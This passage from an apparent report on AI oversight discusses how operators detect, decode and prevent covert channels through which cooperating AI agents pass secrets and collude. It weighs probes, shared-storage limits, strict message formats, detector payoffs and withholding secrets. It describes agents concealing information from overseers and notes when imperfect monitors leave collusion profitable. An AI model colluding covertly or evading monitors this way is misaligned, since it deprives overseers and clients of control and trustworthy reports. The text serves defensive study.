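An operator can detect a covert channel without knowing how it works. Replacing the sender's message can show that information about the secret is getting through, but not which feature of the message carries it. Similarly, tests for transferred bias show that an agent's answers changed, but not how the other agent's text changed them.

To decode a covert channel, an operator has to match the agents' messages to the secrets they carry. An operator who knows the secrets can do this by recording which kinds of message the sender uses for each secret over many rounds. Without that knowledge, the operator has nothing to match the messages against and may notice only that two agents coordinate better than their visible messages explain.

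Intent is harder to establish, because a word with a private meaning, such as "clean", shows up as a channel whether or not the agents meant to conceal anything. Internal probes seem to offer more direct evidence, but the better of Mohsin and Rahman's probes also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents were instructed to collude but made no private deal and did not vote for the target option. In those runs, the probe had detected the instruction rather than a decision to follow it.

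The operator needs different evidence for different decisions. Finding a channel is enough to justify closing it. To tell a client what information leaked, the operator has to know what the messages meant. Intent matters most when the operator is judging whether the same model would use a covert channel again elsewhere, and so far the methods are worst at establishing intent.

### Prevention and its costs

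Given these limits, an operator may do better to give agents less opportunity or reason to form a channel. Rose and colleagues recommend designing groups of agents so that any collusion remains detectable. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channel and verifying agents' claims before others relied on them both significantly reduced collusion.

Restricting shared resources gives agents fewer places to leave messages, so an operator has fewer routes to watch. But agents also use shared storage to avoid duplicating work. Without the database that Martin's agents shared, the lead would have had to pass on everything the helpers needed from one another. An operator can keep shared storage for agents working on the same job and remove it for agents that should be working separately, as in OpenAI's tests.

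Strict message formats close the covert channel by taking away an agent's choice of wording, but they also leave no room for a caveat that the designer did not anticipate, so they can make semantic drift worse. A free-text field would allow such caveats but reopen the channel. Strict formats therefore suit routine exchanges across a confidentiality boundary better than work in which agents have to explain something unexpected.

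An imperfect detector can be more useful when agents gain less from colluding. In the example based on Motwani and colleagues' analysis, secret collusion raised the agents' score by 4 points and carried a penalty of 6 if overseers discovered it. A detector that catches 45% of collusion makes the expected penalty 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 points, which is less than the gain. If the operator changes the scoring so that collusion gains only 2 points, the same expected penalty exceeds the gain. The operator might do this by scoring each agent more on its own work, but that also gives agents less reason to help one another. When collusion is rare, nearly all the penalties would fall on honest agents unless someone confirmed the alarms first.

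The most direct protection is to keep the secret from any agent that writes to those who must not learn it. In the annual-report example, the operator could remove the confidential annex before the reader opens the report, and give it to a separate agent that has no contact with the summariser. The reader could not reveal the price through its wording, its choice of facts or its timing, because it would not know the price. But it also could not notice if a figure in the annex contradicted the report, so a person or the separate agent would have to compare the two.
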